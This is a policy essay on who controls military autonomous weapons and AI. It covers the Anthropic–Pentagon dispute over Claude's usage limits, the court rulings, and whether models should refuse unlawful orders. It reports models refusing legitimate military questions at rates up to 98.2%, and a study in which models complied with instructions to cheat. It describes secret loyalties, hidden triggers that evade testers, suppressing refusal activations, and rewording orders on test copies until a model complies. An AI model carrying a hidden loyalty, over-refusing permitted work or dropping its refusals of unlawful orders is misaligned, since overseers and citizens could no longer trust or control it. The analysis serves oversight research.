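The Senate Armed Services Committee says its bill would permit a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems. Liang reports that this command would train and prepare forces but employ them through the other combatant commands. Control in battle would therefore stay divided among several commanders, at least on paper. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's director of operational testing to ensure the weapons work, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The legislative tracking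 site PolicyRisk says another provision would make the new command's leader the main operational test authority for these systems. The officer who built up the drone force would then also oversee its testing, whereas an independent tester would be more likely to report a secret loyalty or a hidden override.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had a mandate to report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. The group's draft, as it stood in 2025, would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. For other autonomous weapons, the draft calls for human judgement and control suited to the circumstances, including limits on the types of target and on the duration,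 area and scale of an operation.

A limit on scale could restrict how many weapons one person activates at once, but the draft does not require a second person's agreement or address how many weapons a single leader may control. The treaty excludes riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. It probably would not cover a president who used drones to disperse protesters or lock legislators out of parliament, though human rights law would still apply. The talks work by consensus, so a government that wanted to keep sole control of its drones could block any rule against doing so.

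### The case for undivided command

American military doctrine treats unity of command as a basic principle, meaning that all forces pursuing a common aim should operate under one commander with the authority to direct them. The failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in April 1980 shows what can happen without it. An official review later criticised the unclear command relationships at the desert landing site where crews from several services met at night. Eight men died when a helicopter hit a transport aircraft during the withdrawal. The mission had already failed because too few helicopters were working, so clearer command might not have saved it, but confusion about who was in charge made a dangerous situation worse.

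Supporters of a single chain of command also argue that it makes someone responsible. A court knows whom to try if one commander orders an unlawful attack, but if seven people approved it, each can say that they relied on the others, and the experiments on shirking suggest that some of them would have. Signed approvals reduce this problem because they show who agreed to what. But South Korea's courts convicted officers at several levels and also acquitted eight, and blame would be even harder to assign among approvers who each saw only a summary.

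Speed is the objection that matters most to the Pentagon. Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly with military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He was talking about development, but the same concern applies in battle. According to Just Security, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, or about one every 86 seconds. Several key holders could not examine each target at that rate.

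These arguments are strong against sharing decisions about how to fight, as the Soviet commissars did, but weaker against requiring approval for whether or where to fight. After the Bundestag approves a mission, one chain of command runs it, and members of parliament don't vote on targets. Advance permissions for drones could work the same way, leaving one commander in full control within their limits. The commander would still lose time whenever the situation changed and required exceeding those limits, which would matter most in a war abroad.

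Split command fits the principle even better, since every officer in charge of a small group of drones still answers to one general. Congress could protect those posts through the existing review. Reviewers could record how many weapons one person can direct, and any increase could require a new approval. This could restrain a president only if at least one approver were someone the president can't dismiss.

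## Anthropic and the Pentagon: can a supplier or its model hold a veto?

The president can dismiss every official who approves American autonomous weapons, but not the head of a company that supplies the military's software. In early 2026 Anthropic tested that independence by refusing to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for two purposes. The Pentagon called this an attempt to seize a veto and tried to exclude the company from all military work.

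### The two uses Anthropic refused

The most detailed public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

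In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or he might make it supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry in the national interest.

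Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and forbade military contractors to do business with it. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The following morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment and was negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

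### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review it |
| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
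| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had given Anthropic no chance to respond before acting. She also held that Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. But Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she wrote that it was free to choose another supplier.

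The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for the label. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

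Lin's order makes both problems look smaller. The refusals the government kept citing in her court involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" to justify the label, Law&Crime reported.

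Both rulings can stand because each court reviewed a different decision under a different law, and the D.C. Circuit's decisions don't bind a court in California. The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors remain blocked, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). MeriTalk described a similar result in April, when preliminary rulings had split in the same way and contractors couldn't use Claude for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. The courts disagree about why the government acted.

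Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). By mid-November, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when congressional records describe the threats Congress had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

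### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work. The contract language that OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI said in early March that it would add a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

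The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract forbids little that Directive 3000.09 allows. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limits. That could matter now that Trump has ordered a revision of the directive. In an internal memo, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater".

OpenAI may nevertheless have kept more practical control than Anthropic had. It said its models would run only in the cloud, under safety software that it operates, and that its security-cleared staff would be involved. Anthropic had only written limits. According to Lin's order, Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not change or shut down a model once it was in place. If OpenAI's description is accurate, OpenAI could notice a forbidden use and perhaps block it. But it may find this control hard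 to keep under Trump's June memorandum, which rules out such power for suppliers.

### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon's case rests mainly on the fact that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". If every supplier set its own limits, commanders would have to plan around many different sets of rules, which an enemy could also read.

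Depending on a supplier is dangerous even when the supplier means no harm. Michael stated in court that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, which would be unworkable for missile defence. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its usage policy, but deciding on exceptions by phone would come close to taking part. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority thought the president and the secretary must weigh that risk against the others.

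Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits on the use of its models came from its knowledge of how they behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. A manufacturer that thinks its product will kill the wrong people has good reason not to sell it for that use. In its public statement of February 26, Anthropic said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough and that the oversight such weapons need did not yet exist.

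On surveillance, Anthropic objected to the law itself. AI can process information about Americans in ways Congress did not foresee when it wrote the existing rules, so a use may be lawful only because the law is out of date.

The Pentagon is right that a company should not choose among lawful operations. But "all lawful uses" protects people only if someone other than the president can decide in time what is lawful. A president attempting a coup would have lawyers who called the military's use of the model lawful, and a supplier bound by that phrase would have agreed in advance to accept their opinion unless a court stepped in. Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, would not have been much better, because neither covers a general's request that Claude plan the movement of human troops to the parliament building.

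### Did Anthropic hold a key?

Anthropic was never a key holder, because no commander had to wait for its consent. The company could refuse to supply Claude before signing a contract, and afterwards it could complain or sue if it found out that the Pentagon had broken the terms. Hegseth's label did not take Claude out of use immediately either, because the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove the model.

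Anthropic also doesn't fully meet the definition of an independent authority. The president can't appoint or dismiss its directors, but he can punish the company. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Lin's injunction shows that the president can't punish the company entirely at will. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves a large penalty in place, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk. A smaller supplier might not survive long enough to win in court. And if a president successfully used the Defense Production Act as Hegseth threatened, a supplier could lose even the right to withdraw.

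The buyer's ability to switch is a bigger weakness. Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from". The buyer needs only one willing supplier (a 1-of-n rule), so a demand is blocked only if every supplier refuses it. If each supplier independently has an 80% chance of refusing an improper demand, the demand fails 64% of the time with two suppliers and 33% of the time with five. Competition probably makes refusals less likely than this, since each company knows that a rival will take the contract. A government could also use a model with freely downloadable weights, which it can run without anyone's permission.

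Relying on a supplier's veto conflicts with Forethought's advice to buy from several suppliers as a defence against secret loyalties. When an army has more suppliers, each one has less power to subvert it but also less power to restrain it. A legal limit that applied to every supplier would avoid the conflict, but the legislature would then be setting the limit instead of the company.

Even so, a refusal can be useful without blocking anything. Congress and the public learned from the dispute what the Pentagon had asked for, much as a wave of dismissals would reveal that a president was looking for someone to certify a nuclear strike. Switching suppliers also takes time, which could hinder a plotter who needed to act quickly, but a president who planned ahead would choose a compliant supplier a year earlier.

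### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

If a company can't block an order, the model it supplies might, by refusing the order as a soldier can. American military law presumes that orders are lawful and punishes soldiers who disobey lawful ones. But obedience is no defence if the soldier knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

The best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order comes from an Israeli court, which said that such an order has a black flag flying over it. The court was ruling on the killings at Kafr Qasim in October 1956. Border police had orders to shoot anyone outside during a curfew, and they killed nearly 50 Arab villagers who were coming home from work and had not heard about the curfew. Officers in neighbouring villages had received the same orders, but most of them let returning workers through.

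The duty to refuse works best when an order is obviously criminal to the person receiving it, and the acquittals in South Korea suggest that it works badly when a general divides a coup into harmless-looking tasks. A model given only an instruction to guard a bridge would also have difficulty recognizing the coup. A model that plans the whole operation would have much more information, so a duty to refuse could be most valuable in the software that replaces headquarters staff.

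### Teaching a model to refuse

Anthropic has tried to give Claude a similar duty. In January 2026, it published a constitution describing the values it trains Claude to have. Like Forethought, Anthropic is concerned that AI could replace the people a coup depends on. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs require, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic makes the request. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. A separate, absolute rule forbids Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy.

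The constitution asks Claude to object openly and not to deceive or sabotage the people it works for. That makes Claude a much safer subordinate than one that might turn its weapons on a government it judged corrupt, but it also means that Claude would refuse to take part without stopping anyone else. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and, by its own account, doesn't fully fit some specialised ones. Outsiders therefore can't assume that this passage applies to the versions built for national security customers.

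O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would rely on the law instead of a company's idea of legitimacy. They warn of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever directs them, whether or not the instructions are legal. They propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, and that the law place duties directly on the agents, without making them legal persons. They are especially concerned about agents that exercise government power.

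Tying a model's refusals to the law has an advantage over Anthropic's approach, because legislators change the law in public, while a company can rewrite its constitution whenever it likes. But a leader who controls the legislature can legalize a power grab before carrying it out, and a model that only followed the law would then have to help. Someone also has to decide what the law means when it is disputed. If the model must accept the opinion of the president's own lawyers, a corrupt memo would be enough to make it obey. If it relies on its own reading of the law, its training will shape that reading. Requiring the model to refuse until a court has ruled would avoid both problems for a domestic deployment, but not for a missile attack, which leaves no time for a ruling.

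### What tests of refusal have found

Published tests show little about whether a model would refuse to help with a coup. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on cheating. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models to report die rolls on behalf of someone who would profit from higher numbers. When instructed to cheat outright, the models complied in most cases, while fewer than half of the people did. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on cheating in the user's own instructions, which someone planning a coup would leave out. The models tested are now out of date, and models that misreport die rolls might still refuse to help with something as different as an attack on a parliament.

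Models can also refuse too often. The defence company EdgeRunner AI tested 34 models on legitimate military questions written by US Army veterans, and the highest refusal rate was 98.2% (*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, 2026). This supports the Pentagon's complaint, since a soldier who asks how to treat a blast injury or identify an explosive needs an answer.

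EdgeRunner also showed that a buyer can easily remove refusals. Its researchers identified the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and suppressed it. The share of questions their model answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by about 2%. The test did not include unlawful orders, but a technique that suppresses refusals in general might well remove those refusals too. An army that holds a model's weights could therefore remove its refusals, perhaps while only trying to make it more useful.

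Copying makes a model's refusals less dependable in another way. Suppose a plot needs 30 officers, and each independently has a 50% chance of obeying. The chance that all 30 obey is less than one in a billion. If 30 copies of one model replace them, and all respond identically to the same order, the chance is 50%. This exaggerates the contrast, because real officers influence one another, but at Kafr Qasim different people did respond differently to the same order. Identical copies also let a plotter rehearse in private, rewording an order until a test copy accepts it, whereas rehearsing with an officer risks exposure.

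### Whether refusals give the maker hidden power

A company that decides which orders a model will refuse has some power over the army that uses it. The government made this argument against Anthropic after dropping its claim that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation, saying that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. Lin saw no reason to think that Anthropic would do this, and she noted that many other software suppliers could do the same. Her response answers the accusation against Anthropic but not the general problem of suppliers having this power. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

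A secret loyalty could look like a safety feature. A model might refuse to send drones against parliament when one party's president gives the order, but comply when another party's president does. Each refusal would look principled, and only comparing the two cases would reveal the bias. Military testers could make that comparison, and the Pentagon and its contractors do test every new version of Claude before using it. But they judge a model by its answers to sample prompts, so they could miss a response that appears only in rare circumstances. A published constitution helps because testers can check the model against it, but it can't prove that the company trained nothing else into the model.

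If the government wrote the rules, a leader could omit the refusals that would restrain him. A legislature could instead set a short public list of orders that every military model must refuse, such as an order to use force against a court or a parliament. Testers whom neither the supplier nor the president can dismiss would check each version, and the high threshold for software updates would also apply to replacing or retraining a model. No company would choose the list, and a president couldn't escape it by changing suppliers. The testers could still miss a hidden trigger, so the drones would also need a signature check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.
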